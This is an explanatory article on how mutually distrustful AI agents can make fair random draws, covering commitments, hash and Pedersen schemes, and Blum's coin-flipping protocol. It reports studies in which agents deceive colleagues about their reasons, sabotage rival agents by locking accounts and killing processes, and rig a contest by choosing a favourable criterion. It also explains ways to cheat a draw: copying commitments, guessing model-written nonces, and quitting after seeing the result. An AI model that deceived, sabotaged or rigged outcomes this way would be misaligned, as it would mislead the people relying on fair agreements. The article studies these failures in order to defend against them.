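# Shared randomness between AI agents that do not trust each other

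## Why AI agents need a random choice they can all accept

Shared randomness is a random value that two or more parties all use and none of them controls. People have long produced such values with coins, dice and straws, which work largely because everyone can watch. Since the early 1980s, cryptographers have developed methods that let parties who see only each other's messages make a draw that neither side can rig.

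AI agents are programs in which a language model reads messages, uses software tools and acts on someone's behalf. They now face decisions that a random choice could settle, provided that nobody could rig the result. Two agents may want the same job for the people they serve. An agent may have to pick which of another agent's thousand records to inspect, or which step of an opponent's argument to attack in a debate.

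### Coin flips in a simulated office

Agents sometimes turn to a coin flip without being prompted. *Trilemma* (Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi, 2026) describes a simulated company in which four employees each leave the staffing of two tasks to a personal AI agent. The agent reads its employee's messages on Slack, a workplace chat service, and posts there under the employee's name. A manager, Mary, also has an agent. One task, the rollout of a new search ranking, needs a data scientist and a backend engineer. The other, a review of the company's experimentation platform, needs a data scientist and a product manager. Bob is the team's only engineer and Dan its only product manager, so the only open question is which of the two data scientists, Alice or Carol, works with Bob.

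Both refuse to. Private messages that the researchers planted show that Bob has repeatedly harassed them. The system prompt forbids the agents to reveal anything private, but Dan's agent is told to act as "neutral chair" and to keep asking for reasons until it has one it can write down. In the main version of the experiment, only 16 of 70 runs ended with both tasks properly staffed.

In another version, with a stricter secrecy rule, agents mentioned flipping a coin or drawing lots in 11 of 80 runs. Dan's agent made most of the proposals, but agents in every other role also made some. Only two runs included a flip. In one, Dan's agent posted "Flipped — heads", gave Alice the review and sent Carol to work with Bob. Carol's agent kept its claim on the review, and the rollout remained without a data scientist. In the other, Carol's agent had written beforehand, "If it still comes to a coin, I'll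 abide by it", and it moved to the rollout after losing the flip.

The other agents saw only a sentence about the coin toss in a chat channel. The company tools that Taraz and colleagues list cover Slack, the task board, the calendar, phone notifications and the time of day, and none of them tosses a coin. The model behind Dan's agent may simply have written the word "heads", and Carol's agent could not have told whether a coin had been tossed.

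More often, an agent refused the coin flip and gave a public reason that differed from its private one. In a run with the model Kimi K3, Carol's agent objected that a flip would be "a do-over of a closed call". Its private reason was that a flip gave Carol an even chance of ending up with Bob. An agent running on GLM-5.3 replied that a public flip "decides nothing", and Claude Opus 5, in a related version of the experiment, wrote "I do not consent to the lot." In a run without the secrecy rule, Carol's agent had decided not to reveal that a colleague was the obstacle, but changed its mind because it expected a coin flip to do more harm than the disclosure. One agent suspected its rival of prolonging the stalemate to force a flip.

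Taraz and colleagues present these as individual runs that stood out and warn that they are not a representative sample, so the counts can't be used to estimate how often agents in general would propose or refuse a draw. They also call a random draw the obvious fair tie-break here, which seems only half right, because a coin flip is fair between Alice and Carol but does nothing about Bob. An agent that refuses a one-in-two chance of seating its user beside a harasser may be serving that user well. In one run of the main version, the two agents stopped competing and agreed to take the question to Mary together.

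### A contest whose rules one side picks

Agents that have no shared source of randomness may settle on a test instead. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment with three copies of one of the company's Claude models. Each copy had orders to rewrite the same server software in a different programming language, and none knew at first that the others existed. In many runs the agents sabotaged each other, locking each other's accounts and writing scripts that repeatedly killed each other's programs. Claude Mythos 5 did better, with 98% of its 120 runs ending in a truce. In several runs its instances proposed and held a tournament to decide the codebase's language by which one gave the best application performance.

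The agent told to use Rust, a language with a reputation for speed, had privately concluded that "Rust likely wins such a bake-off". It also reminded itself in its reasoning to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". The agents working in Go and TypeScript lost, conceded gracefully and gave up what their own users had asked for.

Speed is a legitimate reason to choose a language, so the tournament was not a sham. But ease of maintenance would also have been a legitimate criterion, and an agent that knows which criterion favours it, and gets to propose the criterion, can more or less pick the winner. No agent can influence a coin toss this way as long as nobody controls the coin. A coin toss cannot identify the better language, but it is useful in disputes where the parties have no criterion that all of them would accept.

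### How a language model comes to write "heads"

Whether an agent's coin flip is actually random depends on the system that generates the result. An instance is one running copy of a model, with its own context (the text it works from), tools and operator. The operator is the person or organisation that runs the instance and controls its software and settings. One research team operated all the instances in the simulated office, but in a real office Alice's agent and Carol's agent could well have different operators, each with an interest in the result.

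The model is a network that computes the probability of each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Ordinary code outside the network, called the sampler, draws one token according to those probabilities, and then the process repeats. The sampler's temperature setting makes the probabilities more or less even. At temperature *T*, the sampler picks token *i* with a probability proportional to exp(*z*ᵢ/*T*), where *z*ᵢ is the score the network gives that token.

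Suppose a model gives "heads" a probability of 0.7 and "tails" 0.3 at temperature 1. The probability of heads is about 0.60 at temperature 2 and about 0.84 at temperature 0.5. Near temperature zero, the model almost always writes "heads". Real models also favour some answers over others, so whoever sets the temperature can change the odds without changing the model.

A sampler's randomness usually comes from a pseudorandom generator. According to *DRBG*, a glossary entry from the US standards agency NIST, such a generator produces a sequence of bits from a secret initial value called the seed. Different seeds give different sequences, according to NIST's *RBG seed*, and reusing a seed repeats the sequence. In principle, then, someone who has the seed, the model, the settings and the prompt can predict the result of the flip.

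Min-entropy measures how hard a value is to guess. Buller, Kaufer and colleagues (2023), in *Discussion on the Full Entropy Assumption of the SP 800-90 Series*, define it as −log₂ of the probability of the most likely value. An even coin has 1 bit of min-entropy, and the 0.7 coin has about 0.51. A generator's output can't have more min-entropy than its seed. If an operator seeds the generator with the clock time in whole seconds, anyone who knows the hour has only 3,600 seeds to try, so the output has at most 11.8 bits of min-entropy even if it is a million digits long.

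A hash function turns an input of any length into an output of fixed length. NIST's *Cryptographic hash function* lists two properties that an approved hash function should have. It should be one-way, so that nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a given output, and collision-resistant, so that nobody can feasibly find two different inputs with the same output. Cryptographers use such functions to build commitments, which are messages that fix a value now and let the sender reveal it later. Hashing adds no min-entropy, so the hash of a predictable input is also predictable, even though it looks random.

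### Five requirements

For Alice's agent and Carol's agent to both accept a draw, it must be unbiased, unpredictable, independent of other choices, agreed by all and checkable afterwards. A draw can do very well on some of these requirements and fail another completely.

Buller and colleagues define an ideal randomness source as one whose bits are unpredictable, unbiased and independent of one another. Their adversary is someone who wants to determine, guess or influence the output. This definition applies to a device, but two agents in a dispute also need to agree on the output and be able to check it.

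A draw is unbiased if each outcome has the probability that the parties intended. The bias of an outcome is the difference between its actual and intended probabilities, so a coin that lands heads with probability 0.7 instead of 0.5 has a bias of 0.2. The intended odds need not be even. If Alice did the unpleasant job last month, she and Carol might agree on a lottery that Alice loses only one time in four. When the parties distrust each other, the odds have to hold whatever any one of them does.

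A draw is unpredictable to a given party if that party cannot guess the result better than chance before the draw is final. Even an unbiased coin toss is predictable to Dan if the coin is already under his hand and he has peeked. Putting events in the right order prevents much of this problem. In *VeriLLM* (2025), a scheme for checking AI computations that run on many people's machines, each machine commits to its results before a public seed determines which positions the checkers inspect. A cheat who knew the positions beforehand could do the honest work only there.

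Two choices are independent if one carries no information about the other. Suppose that the two agents each write 0 or 1, and that Alice wins if the digits match. Even if each agent writes 0 and 1 equally often, Alice will usually win if the agents are copies of one model and tend to write the same digit on the same occasion. Anthropic found copies of Claude making near-identical choices, and *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents* (2026) examines the inputs that agents have in common.

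Besides the coin, the parties need to agree in advance on who draws, when, how many times, and what each outcome means. If Dan's agent decides that heads favours Alice only after it has seen heads, it can choose the winner even with a fair coin. Something similar happened in one office run with the model Qwen3.8 Flash, where the agents disputed the coin rule. Bob's agent reinterpreted which message counted as the first after a 9:50 deadline, and Alice's and Dan's agents checked the timestamps.

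Finally, someone who has only the records should be able to confirm that the value came from the first run of the agreed procedure. If the record is just "Flipped, heads", a chair who dislikes the first flip can flip once more undetected, which raises the chance of the preferred side from a half to three quarters.

### The digits of pi

Suppose the two agents agree to look up one decimal digit of pi. Alice gets the review if the digit is odd, and Carol gets it if the digit is even. The source is excellent by the usual statistical standard, since the ten digits show no statistically significant departure from equal frequency in the counts on the reference site MathWorld. Anyone can check the answer, both sides have agreed to the rule, and the digit is unrelated to anything else the agents choose.

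The decimal expansion of pi is useless as a draw, because either agent can know the result before it agrees to the rule. The decimals begin 1, 4, 1, 5, 9, 2, 6, so an agent that wants an even digit can propose the sixth place and invent an innocent reason for choosing it. This is the same problem as the Rust agent's metric shopping. The equal frequencies of the digits describe the whole sequence and don't protect an agent that has to accept a single digit chosen by the other side. For anyone who has looked up that digit, its min-entropy is zero.

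Choosing a digit further out in pi does not help much. Live Science's *Pi has been calculated to trillions of digits* reports that the technology outlet StorageReview has computed 314 trillion digits on a single server that ran for nearly four months. Anyone with the file can look up any of those digits. A digit beyond them would be harder to find, but the agent with more computing power may see it first, and the other may not have enough computing power to check it. The agents could pick the place at random only if they already had a way to make a random choice together.

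### Accepting the result

A draw that meets all five requirements only produces a value, and someone still has to act on it by taking the seat next to Bob. A fair procedure does not guarantee that the loser will comply, because nothing in the simulated office enforces a staffing decision. The loser of one flip ignored the result, while the loser of the other complied. Compliance is also poor evidence that a procedure was fair, since the losers in Anthropic's experiment complied with the result of a contest that the winner had helped to bias.

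How far an agent's word can be trusted seems to depend heavily on the setting. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues had three frontier models play six repeated games in which each agent made a private plan, announced a move and then moved. Agents had privately planned most of the breaches of their announcements, including more than 90% of those in the conditions with the most deception. The same model could be perfectly honest in one game and break nearly every announcement in another. When different models played together, some treated announcements as binding and others did not, and this mismatch led to payoff gaps that lasted all ten rounds.

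*SCARCE* (Kumar, Abebe and colleagues, 2026) reports more reliable conduct among coding agents that had to share one machine over a series of tasks. Some gave up an immediate advantage to honour an earlier deal, and one wrote that "a commitment that only holds when it's free isn't a commitment" (meaning a promise, not a cryptographic commitment). Such conduct required memory from one task to the next and appeared mainly in recent frontier models. Kumar and colleagues use the term emergent institution for a rule that agents devise themselves and that outlasts the round in which they made it. Taraz and colleagues apply the same term to their coin flips, but it fits loosely there because each office run covers a single morning and the loser never has to face the others again.

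Agents would probably have refused most of the same flips even with a better coin. In its private reasoning during the Kimi K3 run, Carol's agent could not accept one of the two outcomes but had no objection to the coin. With a checkable draw, though, the loser can no longer use the excuse that someone rigged the flip. Operators who also want the result to be binding would have to enforce it without relying on the agents, for instance by letting the task board assign the loser automatically.

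### Who might be cheating

The most obvious party to distrust is the other agent. In the main version of the office experiment, 107 of the 135 agents that tried to avoid Bob made false or misleading statements about why. The agents noticed some of this. A judge model read their reasoning in 82 runs with the strict secrecy rule and found 187 points at which one agent concluded or suspected that another was being untruthful. Thirty-four of those doubts were about Dan's agent, the neutral chair and the agent most likely to flip any coin. Running on the same model did not make the agents trust each other. In Anthropic's experiment, copies of one model also quickly assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose.

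The other agent's operator may well be a bigger worry than the agent itself. The agent can write messages and use its tools, but its operator sets the temperature, can choose the seed, may be able to read the private reasoning, and can run a copy ahead of time to see what it would answer. Anthropic observes that an agent "can be forked or repurposed at will", which nobody can do to a human negotiator. Outsiders see little of this. *EigenAI* (2026) points out that cloud AI services offer no cryptographic assurance that the claimed model ran on the claimed input. The paper presents a product to close this gap, so there is a clear commercial interest, but a customer who receives only text from such a service does have to trust the provider about which model ran and on what input.

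Whoever supplies the inputs can also influence the choice. If a model tends to pick the first name on a list, the person who orders the list can largely decide which name it picks, without access to the model or its sampler. Anyone who words the question or passes the messages along has similar influence. In the simulated office, the researchers had written every old message that the agents consulted. In the main version, 90 of 350 agents correctly reasoned at some point that someone had constructed the situation, the people or the data.

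## Commitments: fixing a value without showing it

Suppose Alice's agent and Carol's agent try to toss a coin over Slack. Each will post a 0 or a 1, and Alice gets the review if the digits match. Messages in a channel arrive one after another, so the agent that posts second sees the other's digit and picks the one that wins. A commitment removes that advantage by letting the first agent keep its digit hidden until the other has answered.

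A commitment is usually compared to a locked box. The sender puts a note inside and hands over the box but keeps the key, so the receiver can't read the note and the sender can't change it. In software, a commitment has two phases. In the commit phase, the sender picks a value *v* and a nonce *n* (a fresh random string), computes *c* = Commit(*v*, *n*) and sends *c*. In the reveal phase, the sender opens the commitment by sending *v* and *n*, and the receiver recomputes Commit(*v*, *n*) and checks that it equals *c*.

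*Towards Reliable and Transparent Vaccine Phase III Trials with Smart Contracts* (Sendin and Miani, 2021) proposes using commitments to keep a vaccine trial blind. The developer commits to the content of each shot, vaccine or placebo, and the commitment serves as the shot's label, which is all that clinics and patients see. Once enough patients have fallen ill, the developer has to reveal which of them got the placebo. Because of the commitments, it can't pass off a vaccine shot as a placebo to make the vaccine look better.

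### Hiding and binding

A commitment is hiding if the receiver learns nothing about the value from *c*, and binding if the sender can't open *c* to a different value. Cryptographers define both properties through games against an adversary.

In the hiding game, the adversary is the receiver. It names any two values, say 0 and 1. An honest sender picks one of them with a fair coin and commits to it, and the adversary looks at *c* and guesses which value the sender picked. Blind guessing wins half the time, and the scheme is hiding if no adversary can do noticeably better. The game lets the adversary name the values because the receiver in a coin toss knows from the start that the value is 0 or 1.

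In the binding game, the adversary is the sender. It wins if it produces one commitment *c* and two openings with different values, (*v*, *n*) and (*v*′, *n*′), that both pass the receiver's check. The adversary chooses the commitment, the values and the nonces, so the scheme must remain binding even if the nonces are not random.

Either property is perfect if it holds against an adversary with unlimited computing power, and computational if it holds only against adversaries with realistic amounts. No scheme can be both perfectly hiding and perfectly binding. Suppose Alice's agent commits to 0 with a perfectly hiding scheme. Some nonce must also turn 1 into the same *c*, since otherwise a receiver with enough time could rule out 1. Finding that nonce may be infeasible in practice, but a sender with unlimited computing power can try them all and then open *c* as either value. If the scheme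 is instead perfectly binding, only one value can produce *c*, and a receiver with unlimited computing power can find it by trying every value and nonce.

One side therefore has to rely on the other's limited computing power. For a coin toss this matters fairly little, because the protection only has to last from the commit to the reveal, perhaps a few seconds. A sender who finds a second opening a year later is too late to change the result, as long as the record shows when the first one arrived.

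### A hash commitment, part by part

The simplest practical scheme uses a hash function H such as SHA-256, whose output is 256 bits long. Alice's agent computes

*c* = H(identity, value, nonce)

where the identity might be "Alice's agent, staffing draw 1", the value is 1 and the nonce is 256 random bits.

The commitment is binding because the hash function H is collision-resistant. To open *c* to 0, Alice's agent would need two different inputs with the same hash. The best general attack is to hash inputs until two outputs match, which takes about 2¹²⁸ attempts for a 256-bit output.

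The nonce makes the commitment hiding, because a receiver testing the guess "1" would have to try it with up to 2²⁵⁶ nonces. Hiding requires slightly more of H than one-wayness. If a good hash function were altered to copy the input bit that holds the value to the front of the output, it would still be one-way and collision-resistant, but *c* would reveal the value. The usual proof therefore assumes that H behaves like a random oracle, an imaginary function that returns fresh random bits for every new input. No real function is a random oracle, but nobody has found a leak of this kind in SHA-256.

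The identity names the committing instance and the draw. It adds nothing to hiding or binding, and many descriptions leave it out. Sendin and Miani's formula, for example, is *C* = H(*v*|*n*), where *v*|*n* means *v* followed by *n*.

Concatenating the value and the nonce can break the binding if their lengths vary. For example, if an auditor commits to inspecting record 17 with a nonce that begins with 4, the same characters also read as record 174 with a nonce one character shorter. The auditor can then open the commitment to either record without finding a hash collision. Giving every field a fixed length prevents this.

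### Pedersen commitments

The lengths of the nonce and the hash output affect how well a hash commitment protects each party. If the sender commits to a single bit by hashing it with a 128-bit nonce using SHA-512, which has a 512-bit output, there are only 2¹²⁸ possible commitments to 0 and as many to 1. The chance that any commitment to 0 matches a commitment to 1 is about 2⁻²⁵⁶ if the hash behaves randomly. Even with unlimited computing power, the sender would almost certainly be unable to change the bit after committing, but the receiver could find the bit by trying all the inputs.

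A Pedersen commitment makes the opposite tradeoff, with perfect hiding and computational binding. The parties agree on a group (a set of numbers whose products stay in the set) and two of its elements, *g* and *h*. To commit to a value *v*, the sender picks a random exponent *r*, which serves as the nonce, and sends *c* = *g*ᵛ*h*ʳ.

A toy version uses remainders after division by 23, with *g* = 2 and *h* = 8. The powers of 2 repeat after 11 steps, so the exponents are remainders after division by 11. Committing to 1 with *r* = 4 gives 2 × 8⁴, which leaves a remainder of 4. Committing to 0 with *r* = 8 gives 8⁸, which also leaves 4. A receiver who sees the 4 learns nothing about the committed value, because each possible value fits exactly one *r* and the sender was equally likely to pick any *r*.

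Binding fails in the toy version because anyone can see that *h* = *g*³, and a sender who knows the 3 can work out the second opening. Anyone with two openings of the same commitment can compute that exponent as (*v* − *v*′)/(*r*′ − *r*). Here that is 1/4, which equals 3 because 4 × 3 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 11. A sender who can cheat can therefore solve the discrete logarithm problem of finding the exponent that turns *g* into *h*, which cryptographers believe is infeasible in a large, well-chosen group. The parties also need to know that nobody chose the exponent first and computed *h* from it, so they usually derive *h* by hashing a public phrase.

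### Guessing the nonce

Without a nonce, a receiver needs at most two guesses to find a committed bit. The SHA-256 hash of the character 0 always begins 5feceb66, and that of the character 1 begins 6b86b273. Carol's agent only has to see which one matches. Hashing Alice's name with the bit doesn't help, because Carol's agent knows the name. In the vaccine trial, a clinic could tell the vaccine from the placebo by hashing two words.

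A nonce that a language model makes up may be hardly better. Irregular, a security firm, gave Claude Opus 4.6 the prompt "Please generate a password" 50 times, each time in a new conversation (*Vibe Password Generation*, reported in Schneier, 2026, *LLMs Generate Predictable Passwords*). One password, `G7$kL9#mQ2&xP4!w`, came back 18 times, and only 30 of the 50 were distinct. Irregular's full list confirms both counts. A probability of 18 in 50 means a min-entropy of about 1.5 bits, although common strength calculators rated a password from this model at around 100 bits. The estimate is uncertain because it rests on 50 runs, but the true figure is probably between 1 and 2 bits.

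Those runs used a temperature of 0.7. At 1.0, Claude's highest setting, the same string came up in 2 of 10 runs, and two of the other eight passwords were also in the earlier list. If agents had used these ten strings as nonces, someone with the earlier list could have worked out four of the ten committed bits by hashing at most 60 inputs per commitment. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash repeated passwords much less often, though nearly all of GPT-5.2's began with the letter v. Fifty runs are too few to estimate how guessable these two models' passwords were.

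Irregular asked for passwords, not nonces, and Opus 4.6 is no longer a current model. A request for 64 hexadecimal characters might well produce more variety. But one of the study's samples of agent-written code contains an access key that looks like a nonce, `4f8a9c2e1b7d3f6a0e5c8b9d`. Its 24 characters alternate between digits and letters, starting with a digit. A random hexadecimal string of that length would show this pattern about once in 36 million attempts.

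An opponent that runs the same model can exploit this especially easily, by generating a few hundred nonces with its own copy and hashing them all.

### Copying a commitment

Sendin and Miani describe a coin toss in which both sides commit to a bit and then reveal it. The result is the XOR of the two bits, which is 0 if they are equal and 1 if they differ. They write that one honest party is enough to make the result random, but this is wrong for the formula as they give it.

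Suppose 0 favours Carol. Alice's agent posts *c*, and Carol's agent posts the same *c* without knowing what it contains. Alice's agent opens with *v* and *n*. Carol's agent then repeats *v* and *n*, and both openings pass the check. The result is *v* XOR *v*, which is 0 for any *v*. Carol is therefore certain to win, even though Alice's agent is honest and the commitment is hiding and binding.

The identity field stops this. Alice's agent checks Carol's opening by computing H("Carol's agent, staffing draw 1", *v*, *n*), which doesn't equal *c*. To make the copy pass, Carol's agent would need an input that begins with its own name and has the same hash as Alice's input, which would be a collision. Each instance needs its own name, since two agents that both commit as "Claude" could still copy each other.

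Refusing duplicates would also stop plain copying, but it isn't enough for Pedersen commitments. Carol's agent can take Alice's *c* = *g*ᵛ*h*ʳ and post *g*/*c* = *g*¹⁻ᵛ*h*⁻ʳ, a valid commitment to the opposite bit. Carol's agent can open it as soon as Alice's agent has revealed *r*. In the toy version, Alice's 4 becomes 12, which opens to 0 with *r* = 7. The XOR is then always 1, so Carol's agent can have whichever result it wants. Giving each sender a different *h* prevents this. Alternatively, only one party can commit while the other answers openly, as in the classic protocol for flipping a coin by message.

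### What the agent needs, and what the other side can check

An agent should use a code tool for both the nonce and the hash. The nonce should come from the operating system's random generator, for the reasons the passwords illustrate. The hash function SHA-256 puts each block of input through 64 rounds of arithmetic, and a single error gives an unrelated result. A model that works through these rounds token by token therefore risks posting a commitment it can never open. This is almost certain if the model writes down 64 plausible hexadecimal digits without computing the hash.

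Agents with access to a secure random generator don't always use it. Irregular found that Claude Code, a coding agent, usually called one when running Opus 4.6 and asked to "generate" a password, but wrote the password itself when asked to "suggest" one. With Opus 4.5 it mostly wrote its own, in one case after reasoning that such a simple request needed no tools. In a run with GPT-5.2-Codex, the password in the model's reasoning differed from the one in its answer. An agent that did this with a nonce could not open its own commitment. Operators can avoid most of these problems with a single command that draws the nonce, stores it and returns only *c*.

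Carol's agent can check that *c* arrived before its own answer, that the opening has the agreed format and the right identity, and that hashing the opening gives *c*. It cannot see Alice's tool, so it cannot tell whether the nonce came from a good generator or whether any tool ran at all.

In a coin toss between Alice and Carol, these checks are enough to protect Carol. Binding doesn't depend on the quality of the nonce, so a weak nonce exposes only Alice, who has every reason to want a strong one. But some senders may want the value to leak. An auditor's agent could commit to the records it will inspect and deliberately use a nonce that the audited company can guess. Someone who reads the opened commitment afterwards would struggle to prove that the agent did this. A commitment also hides nothing from an operator who can read the value and the nonce in the agent's context and its tool's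 files.

### The cryptographic findings of late 2026

A hash commitment is binding if the hash is collision resistant, and hiding if the nonce is unguessable and the hash behaves like a random oracle. A Pedersen commitment needs only a random *r* to be hiding, but its binding depends on the discrete logarithm problem being hard. Recent discoveries by AI systems have cast doubt on the hardness of some versions of that problem.

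On 2 December 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA, 2026) announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) confirmed that each had found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Neither announcement names an algorithm.

The NSA's accompanying advisory lists algorithms that organisations should look for in their systems. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, notes that the list includes elliptic curves other than P-384 and P-521, which are both large. An elliptic curve is a kind of group in which discrete logarithms are hard to compute, and many systems use curves of about 256 bits. Valsorda concludes that these are "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought". Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you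 to hurry*, is less sure, because earlier NSA guidance already specified P-384, which would explain the list without any new attack. Steven Bellovin's reading, in SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026), is closer to Valsorda's. The public wording doesn't settle whether there is a new attack, but two agents that only want to toss a coin can avoid 256-bit curves with no disadvantage.

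If Valsorda is right, a Pedersen commitment on such a curve may no longer bind, although it still hides perfectly. The element *h* usually stays the same from one draw to the next, so even a party that needs months to find the logarithm of *h* could then cheat in every later draw that uses it.

None of these announcements points to a weakness in hash functions. The list that Valsorda quotes contains only public-key methods. Anthropic and OpenAI also state that their findings do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, and one of those standards, the signature scheme SLH-DSA, gets its security from hash functions alone. This evidence is indirect, and AI research could still find weaknesses in hash functions. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* reports a new attack, which affects no system in use, on a version of AES with fewer rounds than the real one. AES is a cipher, but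 like SHA-256 it scrambles data in repeated rounds and has no proof of security based on a well-known mathematical problem.

Anthropic's papers on lattices, another branch of mathematics used in cryptography, do not directly affect either scheme. According to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), the new attack needs a quantum computer and far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations against even the smallest standard version. NIST (2026) has assessed the same results and remains confident in its standards.

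For agents that use hash commitments, the signature on the message is more likely to be the weak point. The identity inside the hash is only text that anyone could type, so Carol's agent relies on the channel *c* arrived on, or a digital signature attached to it, to know that it came from Alice's agent. Ed25519, a common signature scheme, uses one of the curves that Valsorda distrusts. Someone who could forge Alice's signature could post a commitment in her name, however good the hash function is. Valsorda recommends moving signatures to ML-DSA, one of NIST's post-quantum standards, with P-384 or 3,072-bit RSA as a stopgap.

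## Flipping a coin by exchanging messages

Two agents can't copy each other's commitments if only one of them commits. *Coin Flipping by Telephone* (Blum, 1981) presents a protocol that works this way, for a divorced couple who live in different cities and have to settle who gets the car. Without the protocol, whoever calls heads over the phone has no reason to believe the other's report of how the coin landed.

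Damgård and Lunemann (2009), in *Quantum-Secure Coin-Flipping and Applications*, give the protocol in its usual modern form. With the two agents from the simulated office, it runs as follows:

1. Alice's agent picks a random bit *a* and a nonce, and sends a commitment to *a*.
2. Carol's agent picks a random bit *b* and sends it openly.
3. Alice's agent opens the commitment, and Carol's agent checks the opening.
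4. Both agents compute the result, *a* XOR *b*. Alice gets the review if it is 0 (the bits match), and Carol gets it if it is 1.

Blum's own scheme used a squared number as the commitment. Carol's agent multiplies two large secret primes of a certain kind and announces the product *n*. Alice's agent picks a number *x* and sends the remainder of *x*² after division by *n*. Four numbers below *n* give this remainder when squared. A simple calculation labels two of them +1 and the other two −1, and Carol's agent has to guess the label of *x*.

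With *n* = 21, for example, the squares of 2, 5, 16 and 19 all leave a remainder of 4. The label is +1 for 5 and 16, and −1 for 2 and 19. A receiver who sees 4 learns nothing about the label, even with unlimited computing power. A sender who started from 5 and wants to claim 2 instead has to know both numbers, and their difference, 3, is a factor of 21. Cheating is therefore as hard as factoring *n*. Blum proposed a 160-digit *n* and didn't expect its factors to stay hidden for more than five years. Mathematicians have since factored much longer numbers. A hash commitment is also simpler.

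### One honest bit is enough

If one party's bit is uniform and independent of the other's, the result is uniform whatever the other party does. Suppose Carol's agent is honest, so *b* is 0 or 1 with probability 1/2 each. The result is 0 if both bits are 0 or both are 1:

P(result = 0) = P(*a* = 0) × 1/2 + P(*a* = 1) × 1/2 = 1/2

The two probabilities for *a* add up to 1, so their values don't matter. Alice's agent would gain nothing by committing to 1 every time. The same calculation works with the roles reversed.

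Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if the bits are independent, which the commitment is meant to ensure. When Carol's agent is honest, it relies on binding, which stops Alice's agent from changing its committed *a* after seeing *b*. When Alice's agent is honest, it relies on hiding, which stops Carol's agent from learning *a* from the commitment before choosing *b*. Carol's agent can win as often as it can guess *a* from the commitment, so if it guesses correctly 51% of the time, it can win 51% of the time.

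Damgård and Lunemann prove that the protocol also withstands an opponent with a quantum computer, although the agents exchange only ordinary messages. Their proof requires a commitment that is perfectly binding and hides its value from quantum computers.

### From a coin to a number

The same three messages can pick a number from 1 to *n*. One agent chooses *a* and the other chooses *b*, both whole numbers from 0 to *n* − 1, and the result is 1 plus the remainder when *a* + *b* is divided by *n*. For example, if the agents are picking one of 1,000 records and choose 740 and 615, the sum is 1,355, the remainder is 355, and the result is record 356. For any fixed *a*, a uniformly random *b* gives each remainder probability 1/*n*, so one honest agent is again enough to make the result uniform.

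Random generators usually supply bits, however, and converting them carelessly can add bias. Suppose the agents generate a random byte, which has 256 possible values, and use its remainder after division by 100 to pick one of 100 records. Three byte values give each remainder from 0 to 55, but only two give each remainder from 56 to 99. The first 56 records therefore each have a 1.17% chance of selection, and the other 44 each have a 0.78% chance. Whoever numbers the records could put the doubtful ones at the end, which would cut their risk of inspection by more than a fifth from the fair 1%.

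Rejection sampling fixes this. The agents discard any byte of 200 or more and use the next one. Each remainder then occurs exactly twice among the 200 values left. This discards about 22% of bytes, so the agents need some spares, and they should draw them all in one exchange. A new exchange after each rejected byte would give both sides another opportunity to cheat.

Gradwohl, Livne and Rosen (2010), in *Sequential Rationality in Cryptographic Protocols*, show how to produce a long random string by running many of Blum's flips in parallel, using the same three messages as a single flip. With 20 bytes, the chance that the agents have to discard all of them is about one in 16 trillion. Alternatively, they can draw 256 bits, treat them as one number, and take the remainder after dividing by the number of records, *n*. The probability of each record differs from 1/*n* by less than 2⁻²⁵⁶.

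### Weak and matching inputs

Blum assumes that each party has its own true random number generator. If both agents make up their bits, the assumption may fail on both sides. Suppose each agent independently picks heads with probability 0.85, which is about as lopsided as language models can be when asked to flip a coin. The bits match if both are heads or both are tails, so the result is 0 with probability

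0.85 × 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.15 = 0.745

Alice would get the review about three times in four, although neither agent cheated.

XOR reduces the bias somewhat. The XOR of two independent bits with biases *e* and *f* has bias 2*ef*, which is 0.245 here, compared with 0.35 for each coin alone. Each further independent coin with bias 0.35 multiplies the bias by 0.7, so ten coins give a bias of about 0.014. If either *e* or *f* is zero, the result has no bias, as the earlier proof also showed.

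A dishonest opponent can do better than 0.745. If Carol's agent knows that Alice's agent favours heads, it can always send tails and win 85% of the time. The commitment is still hiding in the sense that Carol's agent learns nothing new from it, and the record of the exchange looks normal.

Correlation can do even more damage. If the two bits are always equal, the result is 0 every time, even if each agent picks heads exactly half the time. Two fair bits that match with probability *m* give a result of 0 with probability *m*. Each agent's past flips look fair when checked separately, so the fault only appears when the two lists are compared. It is an obvious risk when both agents are copies of one model.

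An agent can protect itself against all of this by taking its bit from the operating system's random number generator. This works even if the other agent doesn't do the same, as long as the other agent can't predict or copy the bit.

### Leaving after the result

So far, both agents have stayed to the end. But Alice's agent can compute the result as soon as *b* arrives, while Carol's agent has to wait for the opening. If Alice has lost, her agent can stop replying.

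Suppose Carol's agent flips a coin alone if Alice's agent leaves the exchange. Alice's agent stays when it wins, which happens half the time. When it loses, it leaves and gets a second chance when Carol's agent flips. Alice therefore wins with probability 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 3/4, even if the commitment is flawless and Carol's coin is fair.

Starting the protocol again is worse. If the agents allow up to three restarts, Alice loses only if she loses four flips in a row, so she wins with probability 15/16. The agents could also declare the draw void, but this lets Alice's agent veto any unfavorable result. In the simulated office, a void draw would leave the rollout without a data scientist, and an agent trying to keep its user away from Bob may well choose that over losing.

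Leaving can be even more valuable when the draw has many possible outcomes. Suppose 10 of 100 records are faulty and Alice's agent doesn't want them inspected. If it leaves whenever the draw picks a faulty record, and Carol's agent then draws again alone, the chance that an inspector sees a faulty record falls from 10% to 1%.

Carol's agent has less opportunity to do this. If it leaves before sending *b*, it knows nothing about the result. It could wait for the opening and then deny having received it, a trick Blum anticipated, but that denial is hard to maintain in a shared channel with timestamps.

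Cryptographers who want to rule out any gain from quitting early set a strict standard. *On the Complexity of Fair Coin Flipping* (Haitner, Makriyannis and Omri, 2021) requires an honest party to always output a bit, even after catching the other party cheating. A protocol is ε-fair if neither party can move the probability of either outcome more than ε away from 1/2. In Blum's protocol, if the honest party flips again alone after the other quits, ε is 1/4.

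### Cleve's theorem

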